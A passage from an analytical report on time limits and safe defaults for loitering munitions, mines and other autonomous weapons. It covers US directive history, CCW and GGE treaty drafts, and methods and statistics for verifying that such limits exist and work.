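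Returning also takes up much of the flight. Suppose the drone in the example flies straight out at 100 kilometres an hour, loses contact at minute 40 and turns back when its ten-minute contact timer runs out. It reaches home at minute 100. If its targeting system switches off when it turns back, it spends the last 50 minutes of the flight inactive. If a drone with two hours of fuel flew straight out for more than an hour, it could not get back.

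The third default, completing an approved attack, is easiest to defend during the final dive, which lasts only seconds, so the operator's judgement is still current. But if the drone loses sight of an approved lorry and finds it again 20 minutes later, the lorry may have stopped outside a clinic. This default therefore needs its own time limit.

What counts as choosing a target also matters. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised Directive 3000.09, accepts the choice of a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Without that distinction, a drone programmed to attack any tank could count as attacking only chosen targets.

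When the Harpy works autonomously, it keeps searching after losing its communications link, so only a launch timer or its fuel supply can limit how long it searches.

Designers can also combine these defaults. A drone could finish a dive on an approved target, then leave the jammed area and try to restore contact, and come down at a planned site if that failed. Its launch timer would keep running throughout. The attacker would give up less than with immediate self-destruction, and the drone still could not choose a new target alone.

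### The lost-communications clause in Directive 3000.09

The first version of the American directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required certain weapons to be designed so that they could not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed or deteriorated. They could still attack targets "previously selected by an authorized human operator", so the rule was a version of the third default. Administrative amendments in 2017 left it in place.

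The clause covered only semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person selects, and only those on unmanned platforms. It was meant to prevent such a weapon from becoming autonomous if it lost communications. It set no limit on how long the weapon could pursue a chosen target. Weapons that were autonomous from the start fell outside the clause and normally needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the directive made exceptions, mainly for supervised defences.

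The 2023 version omits the clause. The practical difference may be small, because under the new text a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes generally needs senior approval. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails should therefore need that approval. The 2012 version also allowed senior officials to approve weapons outside its standard policies, so its clause was never an absolute ban.

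The change matters more for accidents. The old clause stated what the design had to prevent when communications failed. The new definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on the targets it is "intended" to engage, and a fault that appears after the link fails is by definition unintended. The 2023 directive covers such faults under its general duty to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. Its list of possible causes includes jamming and spoofing and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, still includes degraded communications.

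But the Department of Defense defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, and says explicitly that this does not mean never engaging targets. This definition gives designers more room than the old clause did to let a weapon continue after it loses contact.

The directive's timing rule partly fills the gap. Once the link has failed, a weapon that exceeds its intended time or area cannot get more input from an operator, so it has to end the engagement. But if the commander intended a two-hour search, the rule would not necessarily stop the drone in the example at minute 50.

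The 2023 directive also relies more on networks in one respect. Both versions exempt certain supervised defensive weapons from senior review, but the newer one extends the exemption to weapons that defend an installation from elsewhere and to those that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. By definition, operators must be able to intervene before a supervised weapon does unacceptable damage, even after a failure. If the operators are far away, that ability may depend on a communications link, so the weapon needs a safe default for when the link fails.

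The 2023 text may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days. It also called for annual reviews to keep up with changes in artificial intelligence.

The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has no clause on lost communications. Its clause against weapons changing their own mission parameters might prohibit a drone that loses contact from adding new kinds of target on its own during a flight. It would probably not prohibit a crew from programming the same change before launch, because a person would have made the choice.

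## Extending, reactivating and reusing an expired weapon

A working timer may not end the danger, because a crew can extend it, reactivate the weapon after it expires or launch another in its place. The owner breaches a limit if a weapon is active when the rule forbids it, and evades the limit if each weapon obeys the wording but people in the area stay at risk for much longer than the drafters intended. In a lawful renewal, someone with the authority to continue the attack reassesses the situation and sets a new limit.

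| What happens | Effect on the limit | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator extends the limit during the mission | Renewal if the rules allow it and the operator reassesses the attack; otherwise a breach | No end state, because the weapon has not expired; only a maximum that the crew cannot change remotely |
| A dormant weapon wakes | Breach if the limit runs from laying and has passed; evasion if the limit counts only waking time | Explosion or a spent battery, on a deadline that runs from laying |
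| Somebody restores an expired weapon | Breach, unless the owner recovers it and launches it again after a new assessment | Explosion; permanent loss of an essential part also prevents restoration by remote command |
| The weapon's software changes its own limit | Breach | Explosion or permanent shutdown, by a mechanism the software cannot control |
| Somebody else recovers the explosive | No breach, because the active life has ended, but the residual hazard remains | Explosion |
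| A fresh weapon replaces each expired one | Evasion, unless somebody reassesses the attack before each launch | No end state |

Landing and returning do nothing to prevent reuse. Designers usually choose them so that the owner can use the weapon again.

### Why the landmine rules rely on dead batteries

The CCW's *Amended Protocol II* requires self-deactivation to work through the "irreversible exhaustion" of a battery or another essential part. The looser original protocol of 1980 let an army scatter mines without accurately recording their location if each mine had a neutralizing mechanism, which the army was allowed to operate by remote control. A mine that relied on remote control stayed live if the army lost the link or never sent the order.

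The 1996 text does not explain why the exhaustion has to be irreversible, but the likely reason is that self-deactivation is the back-up on scattered mines and has to work without human help after the main mechanism has failed. A battery that fades in freezing weather may recover when the weather warms up, so if a temporary loss of power were enough, a mine could seem to meet its 120-day limit in January and kill someone in April. A drone that recharges from a solar panel would not meet the definition either, because sunlight can restore its battery's charge.

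Software can mark a weapon as expired by storing a value in memory, which the program checks before it allows an attack. This gives weaker assurance than a spent battery because the power supply, the sensor and the warhead all still work. The weapon stays safe only as long as the memory holds the right value and the program keeps checking it. A restart, a faulty update or an order from the owner could change the value or stop the check. An outsider would also have to inspect the software to know what the value does.

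A spent battery does not remove the explosive or stop someone with a workshop from repairing the weapon. It mainly ensures that a weapon left in the field will not reactivate by itself or on a remote command. Designers can get more precise timing by having a clock permanently break a connection the weapon needs to fire. This is as hard to reverse as a dead battery, but it depends on the clock, so it would be a poor back-up for another clock.

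### Dormant and remotely controlled sea mines

Navies often lay mines that stay dormant at first, so that the ship or aircraft laying them can get clear. The delay can protect neutrals too. In May 1972 President Nixon announced that the United States was mining North Vietnam's ports, and that foreign ships had three daylight periods to leave before the mines became active. The mines then armed automatically, so the Americans had to judge in advance what shipping would be there three days later.

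Some Second World War mines counted the ships that passed and exploded under a later one, so a minesweeper's crew could cross a channel several times and wrongly report it clear. These mines appeared dormant while counting, but their sensors were working throughout, so that time is part of their active life.

Remote control lets a mine wait much longer before it is used. The U.S. Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations distinguishes armed mines from controlled mines, which have no destructive capability until they receive an arming order. A controlled mine could lie on the seabed for a year and be active for one afternoon. If a 30-day limit counted only active time, a navy could spread those 30 days over several years. The CCW protocol avoids this problem on land by counting from the day a mine is laid. At sea, a navy might reasonably object that such a rule would retire mines that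 had never been armed. Two limits would answer that objection, one on the total time in the water and one on the active time after each order.

An arming order is a new human decision, so it resembles launching a new weapon more than reactivating an expired one. But the person who sends it needs to know what ships are in the area that day. The order should also expire automatically, because the navy may not be able to reach the mine again to switch it off.

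### Spider and the battlefield override

The US Army developed the Spider munition as an alternative to ordinary anti-personnel mines. Soldiers place the munitions by hand, and one operator monitors up to 84, according to Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines* (2005). When somebody touches a tripwire, the operator receives a signal and decides whether to fire. Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* gives the operator's range as about 1.5 kilometres, or 4 kilometres with a repeater.

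Spider's original design also included a "battlefield override". With the override on, anyone who touched a tripwire would have set off the munition directly, so the munitions could have fired without a person deciding when for the rest of their active life. The override would not have extended that life.

The Pentagon justified the override to Congress in 2001 by saying that the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed a system without it would be inadequate for battlefield conditions and against electronic countermeasures, which include jamming. The override would have let an attack continue after the link failed, whereas a contact timer would have ended it. In 2004 the Pentagon added that the operator could regain control at any time. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a jammer that stopped the operator from firing a munition would probably also stop the operator from turning off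 the override.

American officials said that self-destruction would limit how long such mines could stay in victim-activated mode. Human Rights Watch objected that the Mine Ban Convention prohibits victim activation for any length of time. The United States was not a party to the convention, but in a 2002 report on the defence budget, House and Senate negotiators had directed the Army to ensure that a related programme, its next "intelligent minefield", complied with it.

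The CCW protocol, which does bind the United States, treats hand-laid munitions that a soldier fires by remote control separately from mines. Switching on the override could therefore have turned Spider into an anti-personnel mine some time after it was in place. Outside a fenced and monitored area, the 30-day and 120-day limits would then have run from the day soldiers laid it.

The Army eventually removed the override and permanently configured Spider for operator control. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, describes it as a landmine alternative that the Army uses to satisfy the 2004 landmine policy. In Shephard Media's *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)*, the Army's product manager, Lieutenant Colonel O'Neal Williams, said a person now "has to actually press the button to detonate it". C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) described Spider as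 different from a landmine only if a person stayed in control and soldiers collected the munitions afterwards.

The Pentagon had described the override as a software feature, so a later version could in principle restore it unless the Army also changed the hardware. The American policy of December 2025 would apparently allow the override to be restored if the munitions had the required timers. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether this had happened. In 2005 Human Rights Watch could not establish whether Matrix, a related system that the Army planned to send to Iraq, had the same override, although the programme manager said that Matrix used no tripwires.

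### What permanent shutdown costs the owner

Spider's price also gave the Army good reason to collect the equipment and use it again. The 2005 budget allowed $390 million for 1,620 systems and their munitions, or about $240,000 per system. The Army required each munition control unit, the part that holds the launchers, to last for up to seven uses before repair. DOT&E reported that only nine of 30 units did so in a May 2010 test.

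The units also "sterilize" themselves, or permanently stop working, if somebody tampers with them. This makes them less useful to an enemy, but in the same test 22 of 43 new units sterilized without any tampering. DOT&E blamed the complexity of the software and safety features. At that rate, a platoon would need to bring about 41 units to have 20 that worked. The figures come from a small test of an early version, but they show why soldiers may dislike a shutdown they cannot undo.

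With reversible shutdown, the owner avoids these losses. A crew can correct a false alarm, recover a drone that found no target, or stop an attack early without destroying the weapon. Crews may also be more willing to stop if they lose less by doing so.

Outsiders have more reason to trust a permanent shutdown than a reversible one. Suppose that, after a ceasefire, a country announces that it has switched off its 50 mines in a strait. If it can switch them on again, ships are safe only as long as it keeps its word. If the batteries are dead, ships still depend on the announcement being true, but not on the government's later decisions. A permanent shutdown can also benefit the mines' owner, since merchant ships may return sooner.

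A compromise is to design a weapon that permanently stops responding to remote commands once it expires, but that the owner's workshop can refurbish after recovery. The owner saves most of the cost, and people nearby know that a weapon still lying in the field should not reactivate. This works less well when an army retreats, because the enemy or an armed group may reach the weapons first.

### When somebody else finds the explosive

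Armed groups have repeatedly made new weapons from failed or abandoned munitions. The American military estimated that most of the mines and booby traps its troops faced in Vietnam were American-made or contained American parts. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, insurgents built roadside bombs with shells they took from unguarded depots. Israeli officials said in early 2024 that Hamas was making rockets and other weapons from Israeli munitions that had failed to explode in Gaza.

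The ICRC warns that armed groups may likewise acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people. It bases this warning on experience with other weapons, and the cases from Vietnam, Iraq and Gaza mostly involve reusing explosives rather than reviving an expired timer or sensor. Explosives are easier to reuse because the original electronics need not work, so a dead battery or locked computer offers little protection against this kind of reuse.

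When it works, self-destruction is the only end state that reliably removes the explosive. Returning the weapon to its owner also keeps the explosive away from other people, as long as the owner can guard it. Self-destruction can injure people nearby, so a designer may have to choose between accepting a small danger at a known time and leaving explosive that people could find and use long afterwards.

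### When a weapon changes its own limit

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A time limit would naturally count as a mission parameter.

The *CCW Report*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says that some participants at a meeting in January 2026 were concerned about the word "significantly". Software that adds five minutes to a one-hour search twelve times doubles the limit, though each extension may seem insignificant. The clause would be stronger if it compared the total change with the limit a person originally set.

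"Human intervention" is also open to interpretation. Shortly before the experts adopted their final report in September, Turkey said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorized earlier. The statement, recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript, suggests that the clause was still in the text in some form. Austria later complained to a United Nations preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, so the wording may still have changed that evening.

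On Turkey's reading, a commander would not break the clause by authorizing a one-hour search before launch and allowing the software to add up to three hours if it found no target. For anyone on the ground, this is in effect a four-hour limit, so the commander should judge before launch whether all four hours would be lawful.

A network makes it harder to tell whether the weapon changed its own limit. Suppose a program at headquarters automatically renews a drone's permission to attack. If the program is part of the weapon system, the system has changed its own parameters. Otherwise, the clause may not apply, even though no person made the decision. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the September text covers components "operating together". He argues that the newer wording may include a looser and changing network.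 On that reading, the program would more easily count as part of the system, and the clause would then apply.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the references to design and development were dropped. This weakens any rule against self-modification, because engineers have to build in that protection before a crew uses the weapon.

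### Can people renew a limit until it means nothing?

The clause restricts only changes made by the system, so a crew can extend the limit as often as it likes. A permission that lapses unless renewed still stops the weapon when the crew loses contact, but it does not restrain a crew determined to continue.

How much each renewal protects civilians depends on what the operator checks. Suppose one person supervises ten drones, each with permission to attack for ten minutes at a time. The operator has to handle 60 renewals an hour. If a proper check of the area takes three minutes, the operator can do only 20 an hour, so at least 40 permissions must lapse or be renewed without one. Half-hour permissions would require 20 checks an hour, which would take all of the operator's time. Longer permissions could therefore be safer while the link works, but a drone that lost contact would also stay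 active for longer. Giving the operator fewer drones avoids that trade-off.

Governments could also set a maximum total time, or require a more senior officer to approve any extension beyond a certain point. A written reason for each renewal would help investigators distinguish a real decision from a habit. These measures would not make repeated renewal unlawful in itself. A commander who watches an empty stretch of sea all day, and confirms every half-hour that no civilian ship has entered it, can have as sound a basis for the tenth renewal as for the first.

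Replacement is harder to control because each new weapon starts with a full time limit. American aircraft laid the first mines in North Vietnam in May 1972 and thousands more over the following months, partly to renew existing minefields. The mines had limited lives, but the port of Haiphong stayed closed until after the peace agreement of January 1973. On land, an army could re-lay a field of 30-day mines every month for a year without breaking the CCW protocol's time limits. The field would stay live all year, and each of the twelve batches would leave some mines that failed to expire.

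Under the protocol, the army must record the mines and take precautions again for each batch, so it has to make some new decisions. But a farmer who cannot enter the field for a year gains little if each mine was supposed to last no longer than a month. To protect the farmer, a rule would have to limit the total time the army keeps the field under threat, however many mines it uses.

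## Verifying that a time limit exists and works

Suppose a government announces that its loitering munitions stop searching for targets two hours after launch. A neighbouring state or a relief agency can rely on this only if four separate claims are true:

| Claim | Evidence that would show it | Who could obtain it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design contains a limit | Drawings, program code, a dismantled sample | The owner and the manufacturer; an inspector they admit; an enemy who captures one | Weapons that differ from the design |
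| Every weapon in the stock matches the design | Inspection of weapons picked at random | The owner; an inspector with access to the depots | Undeclared weapons and later changes |
| The limit works at the stated rate | A large number of timed tests | The owner; an outsider who can watch the tests or buy the weapon | Conditions that nobody tested |
| The crew set and obeyed the limit on a given mission | Records of the launch, the settings, contact and the end of the flight | The force that flew the mission; to some extent, whoever finds the wreckage | Anything the weapon did not record |

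Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. The argument over the American mines in Kuwait and the M85 bomblets in Lebanon was about how often their self-destruct mechanisms worked. Nobody disputed that the mechanisms existed. For the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, the missing evidence was about what they did on particular missions.

A time limit set in software needs two kinds of verification, which are easily confused. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, points out that arms-control officials use the word for judging whether a state is keeping its obligations, while computer scientists use it for analysing whether software behaves as expected.

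### What a proof about software can show

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program, or a simplified model of it, has a stated property in every case the model covers, whereas a test flight covers only one case.

For a two-hour limit, the property might be that the drone cannot begin an attack once 7,200 seconds have passed since launch. An engineer describes the drone as a set of states, such as searching, diving and expired, with clocks and rules for moving between states. A program called a model checker then looks for any sequence of events that breaks the limit. Time can take infinitely many values, but the checker makes the search finite by grouping values that lead to the same behaviour.

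Suppose a software fault resets the timer whenever the drone's computer restarts. A hundred test flights without a restart would all end on time. A model checker would find the fault and print an example, such as a launch, a restart at minute 90 and an attack at minute 150, but only if the engineer had included restarts in the model. Otherwise, the checker would report that the limit always holds, even though the drone could exceed it.

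A drone proven unable to begin an attack after two hours may still start a dive one second before the deadline and strike after it. Engineers could instead prove that the drone cannot strike after the deadline, but the software would then have to refuse any dive it could not finish in time. Outsiders need to know which of these the manufacturer proved.

A proof is good evidence about the logic of the design, but somebody still has to test the hardware and check that the weapons in the depot run the program that the engineers analysed. The proof assumes that the clock is accurate. If a damaged clock counts one second for every two that pass, correct software will end a two-hour search after four hours. The proof may also assume that the switch controlled by the software disables the warhead.

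### Physical timers and software settings

An inspector can open a sample mine, identify its clock and battery, and measure how long each lasts. To change the limit later, the owner would normally have to open the mines one by one, which takes a lot of work and may leave traces.

A software limit has no visible parts, and the owner might change it on every drone in a depot with a single update. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that changing a software setting could be enough to make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that armed forces would find software inspections much too intrusive, and that even if they allowed one, they could load a different version soon afterwards. He concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously.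 A time limit is at least as easy to change, because it may be a single number that the crew is supposed to set before each flight.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI systems have no test for harmful behaviour comparable to those used in nuclear arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell one type of missile from another, and trained experts could check the result against an objective standard. A time limit is easier to test than most AI behaviour, since an inspector with a stopwatch can see when a drone stops searching. But the result applies only to that drone, with that software and that setting.

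Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only part of the weapon. The owner would divide it into "quarantine zones", which are closed to inspectors, and "verification zones", which are open to them. A checkpoint would control which instructions can pass into an open zone. In his example, inspectors examine the part of a drone that releases its weapons and trace where its orders come from, but they cannot inspect the fuel system.

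Mittelsteadt designed this to show that artificial intelligence does not control the use of force, but it may suit time limits even better. A small separate circuit could hold a clock and let the warhead arm only until the deadline. Inspectors would need to see that circuit and its connections, but the army could keep its target-recognition software secret, as long as nothing in it could override the clock. Few existing weapons are likely to be built this way. He expects states would have to introduce such designs gradually, as they develop new systems.

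He suggests detecting later changes with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a very different one, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the string. An inspector could record the hash of the approved program and compare it with the hash at the next visit, without keeping a copy of the code.

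If the hash covers the mission settings, it will change whenever a crew legitimately extends a search's time limit from 60 minutes to 90, but if it leaves them out, it won't reveal a change from 60 minutes to 600. A sensible design would put a fixed maximum in the hashed program and record each mission's setting separately. The inspector would also need assurance that the hash came from the program the drone runs. Even then, a matching hash shows only that the program hasn't changed, so it wouldn't reveal a fault in the approved version.

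Mittelsteadt also considers a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic signals a computer gives off as it runs, and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. He cites research in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. He acknowledges that ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers might alter the pattern, which is a serious drawback for a weapon meant for a jammed battlefield. The method might also fail to detect that someone had extended the time limit, because the drone would run much the same code for longer.

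### How many tests a failure rate needs

If each timer works with probability *r*, and the timers succeed or fail independently, the chance that all *n* work is *r*^*n*. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its timers are at least 90% reliable and shows ten successful tests. If the true figure were exactly 90%, all ten tests would succeed 35% of the time. If it were 80%, they would still all succeed 11% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence for the manufacturer's claim.

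A common standard is 95% confidence, which means that a timer no better than the claimed figure would pass the whole series at most 5% of the time. With no failures, that requires:

*r*^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *r*

At 90% reliability the formula gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 tests. If one timer fails, the tester needs a longer series to reach the same confidence:

| Reliability to be shown | Tests with no failures | Tests with one failure |
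|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The CCW's landmine protocol uses the reliabilities in the top and bottom rows. A manufacturer could show compliance at 95% confidence by testing 29 mines and finding that all self-destruct within 30 days, and testing 2,995 and finding that none still functions as a mine at day 120. The second test is expensive. A mine that stays live once in 2,000 times has half the failure rate the protocol allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. The manufacturer would have to run an even larger test that permits some failures, or build a mine much more reliable than the protocol requires.

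The same arithmetic applies to the American claims. The Pentagon told GAO that tests of nearly 67,000 mines had left none live. That supports, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than about 45 live mines in a million under the test conditions. The Pentagon's 2020 figure was lower, at 6 in a million, and showing that directly would take about 500,000 tests without a failure. If the Pentagon reached that figure by multiplying the failure rates of separate mechanisms, the figure depends on those mechanisms failing independently.

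All these numbers apply only to the conditions tested. Tests on new mines in dry sand do not establish a failure rate for old mines in snow. A manufacturer trying to show 99.9% reliability separately in sand, snow, mud and forest would need 2,995 successes in each, or nearly 12,000 altogether. Norway's test of 9,408 bomblets was easily large enough to measure their failure rate on hard gravel, but it was a poor guide to what happened in Lebanon, and testing more on the same gravel would not have helped.

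The tested weapons also have to represent the stock. Suppose one production batch in 20 has a defect that disables every timer in it. A tester who takes all 299 samples from a single batch has a 95% chance of choosing a good batch and wrongly concluding that the timers are at least 99% reliable. Samples drawn from the whole stock would almost certainly include at least one defective timer.

Outsiders have to know about every series of tests, including the unsuccessful ones. A timer that is 90% reliable has about a 5% chance of passing 29 tests without a failure. If the manufacturer runs ten such series, the chance that at least one has no failures rises to 38%, and the manufacturer could publish only that one. An independent observer can prevent this by agreeing the test plan in advance and recording all the results.

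Inspectors can use similar arithmetic to check whether a stock matches its design. If they examine 299 drones chosen at random from 10,000 and all of them match, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% differ. Almost 100 drones could still lack a working limit. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered drone, they would have to examine 9,500. Random inspection is therefore much better at finding a widespread fault than a small reserve of altered drones, and inspectors cannot sample weapons kept in an undeclared depot.

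### What the mine and cluster-munition treaties provide

Amended Protocol II requires annual reports, which should cover the steps a state has taken to meet the technical requirements. States must also enact penalties for serious violations by people under their control and consult one another about problems. But a government can report that its mines meet the limits of 10% and one in a thousand without publishing any test results, and the protocol does not provide for factory inspections.

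The Mine Ban Convention goes further. Its parties report how many anti-personnel mines they hold, by type, and their progress in destroying them. If one party suspects another of a violation, it can ask for clarification through the UN secretary-general. A meeting of the parties can then authorize a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts, by majority vote if necessary. The experts may normally stay up to 14 days, and the host may make arrangements to protect sensitive equipment and information.

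The Convention on Cluster Munitions also requires reports and has a procedure for requesting clarification. It lets the parties adopt further procedures for establishing facts, but does not itself provide for a fact-finding mission like the one in the mine treaty. Gubrud and Altmann describe the civil-society researchers who monitor both treaties as a respected "de facto" verification mechanism. Those researchers can collect photographs, official statements and casualty records, but they cannot demand entry to a depot.

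Neither convention was designed to check timers. The Mine Ban Convention prohibits anti-personnel mines with or without them. The cluster-munition treaty takes timers into account, but a weapon that meets all the conditions for exemption is legally not a cluster munition, so its owner has no duty to report it. The owner therefore decides whether the self-destruct mechanism qualifies, and the treaty sets no maximum failure rate.

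Weak oversight is common in arms control. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight: independent verification, reports by the states themselves, consultation, and none. Nearly 40% fell into the last group. Seventeen new agreements in the 1990s provided for independent verification, but none in the 2000s did. The study came out of a two-day research event, and it classifies what the agreements provide for, not how well states obeyed them.

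Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers as rules that states regularly respect despite the lack of compliance measures. But a time limit is harder for outsiders to check than a ban on a type of bullet. A surgeon may recover an expanded bullet from a wound, but a wound doesn't show whether the weapon that caused it had passed its time limit.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that procedural disagreements also prevented the CCW's November 2026 review conference from reviewing how states were implementing the convention, which disappointed the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu.

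### Sealed records of a mission

Because software can change so easily, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks after the event. They wanted a treaty that banned autonomous attacks, so their system is meant to prove that a person ordered each one. It works in these steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
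2. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of this record with the time of the attack order.
3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from an international organization periodically collect the hashes, while the state keeps the full records.
5. If a suspicion arises later, the state hands over the record, and the organization checks that it still produces the original hash.

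The order's recorded time must be earlier than the shot's, or the order could not have caused the shot. The organization learns nothing useful from the hashes alone. Altmann's 2024 version lets the state wait until the record has lost its military value, which would probably take some months and seldom much more than a year. The organization could choose attacks to check at random or in response to a suspicion, such as a reaction too fast for a human.

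Gubrud and Altmann's system of attack records would need substantial changes to verify a time limit. An attack without an operator's order violates a ban on autonomous attacks, but under a time limit the drone may lawfully attack without an order until its time runs out, so the lack of an order does not prove a violation. The record would have to begin at activation and include the time limit, any extension, each loss of contact and the moment the search ended. It would also have to cover flights that ended without an attack, which their proposal leaves out.

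The crew could also seal the mission settings before launch by hashing the time limit, area and target types and depositing the hash with the organization, so that the commander could not later claim that a one-hour limit had been two hours. The hashed file would need to include a long random number, or an enemy could hash every likely setting and see which one matched. Numbering each launch with a counter would help to expose missing records.

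Loitering munitions pose a special problem because a successful attack destroys the onboard recorder. Altmann suggests that such a weapon should send its information to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station should compute both hashes. This requires a working data link, so if jamming has cut the link, the station receives nothing about the period that a contact timer is supposed to limit.

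Other evidence may fill part of the gap. Suppose a drone with a ten-minute contact timer loses its link at 12:40 p.m. and hits a lorry at 1:05 p.m. The station's sealed record gives the time of the last contact, and a bystander's phone may give the time of the explosion. If fragments identify the drone, investigators can show, without seeing its code, that it attacked 15 minutes after its time limit. If the drone instead fell into a lake, they might never learn when its search ended.

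A sealed record can show that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was accurate when it was sealed. A force might feed false information into the recorder or leave some flights out. Altmann says that the possibility of cheating and the measures against it still need systematic study, and that nobody has yet developed the rules for self-destructing weapons.

He considers the extra cost negligible next to that of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a large aircraft that flies for years, but less so for cheap expendable drones. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones. If a recorder cost $50, equipping a million drones would cost $50 million, and inspectors could examine only a small fraction of them before launch. Records at the control stations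 would be more practical, although they would share the weakness that a station cannot monitor the drone when the link fails.

### Evidence from recovered drones

Kallenborn recommends inspecting drones that crash or are shot down, which does not require the owner's cooperation. Investigators may recover flight logs, altitude data, images and video. They can also examine the hardware. If a drone has no means of receiving remote orders, for instance, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously.

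The most useful finds for checking a time limit would be the launch time, the settings and the time of last contact. A log showing an attack three hours into a two-hour mission would be strong evidence if its clock was right. Radio intercepts of the crew's orders might show that somebody had extended the limit. Witnesses who filmed the same drone over several hours could help, though they would seldom know when it took off.

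Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves to keep it from an enemy. Self-destruction removes explosive that could injure a farmer, but it may destroy the only independent record of whether the time limit worked. A drone could send its log before destroying itself, if it still had a link. The drones that investigators find intact are also an unrepresentative sample, because those that destroyed themselves on time leave only fragments. Investigators could use the intact drones to prove that particular limits failed, but not to calculate a failure rate.

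### Secrecy and the dispute over source code

Any of these checks may reveal something the owner wants to hide. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say that the openness needed to prove compliance risks exposing weaknesses a rival could exploit. Lamberth and Scharre still think several methods could make verification of military software possible, though difficult.

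An article in War on the Rocks argues that restricting checks to protect valuable information leaves doubts, which opponents of an agreement can use to demand more checks. Each extra check may then reveal more of that information. Better analytical tools might catch more violations, but they might also let inspectors infer more than the owner agreed to show.

The time limit itself can be secret, since a radar crew that knew it could outwait the drones. An army could reasonably refuse to publish its settings before an attack, but it would have much less reason to refuse once the operation was over. If the army sealed a record of the setting before the attack and opened it months later, investigators could check the limit without helping the enemy during the attack.

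Source code is more sensitive because it may show how a drone recognizes targets or resists jamming. In September 2026 Turkey's delegate told the CCW experts that nothing in their report should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", and asked for the statement to go into the meeting's record. The quotation comes from an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript that no longer matches the audio on the website, so the exact words are uncertain.

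Turkey's interpretation of the text does not bind other governments. Turkey also ruled out only a duty to share code, so a state could still share it voluntarily. The available accounts of the report do not suggest that it contained such a duty. According to another United Nations transcript, when the chair presented the report the following week, he mentioned measures on human control, risk, responsibility and accountability, but no inspections. The measures of control in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS were likewise duties for states, and outsiders had no role in checking them.

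The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will records that at a meeting in January 2026, some participants objected to the loss of earlier language on traceability, predictability and reliability. One delegation wanted effective oversight of development and supply chains. Traceability would have been particularly useful for time limits, since an investigator needs to know who set the limit and who extended it. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, and would probably also want each state to choose what evidence to show.

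Inspectors could do many checks without seeing source code, such as timing sample weapons, comparing hashes or examining sealed mission records. However, these checks could miss a hidden command that extends the limit, because a test would not reveal a command that nobody sent. The strongest reason for asking to see the code is that it might reveal such a command. A separate physical timer that no command can extend would remove much of the need to see the code, although inspectors would then have to examine the timer and its connections. Turkey's phrase "proprietary technologies" is broad enough that a manufacturer might object to that inspection as well.
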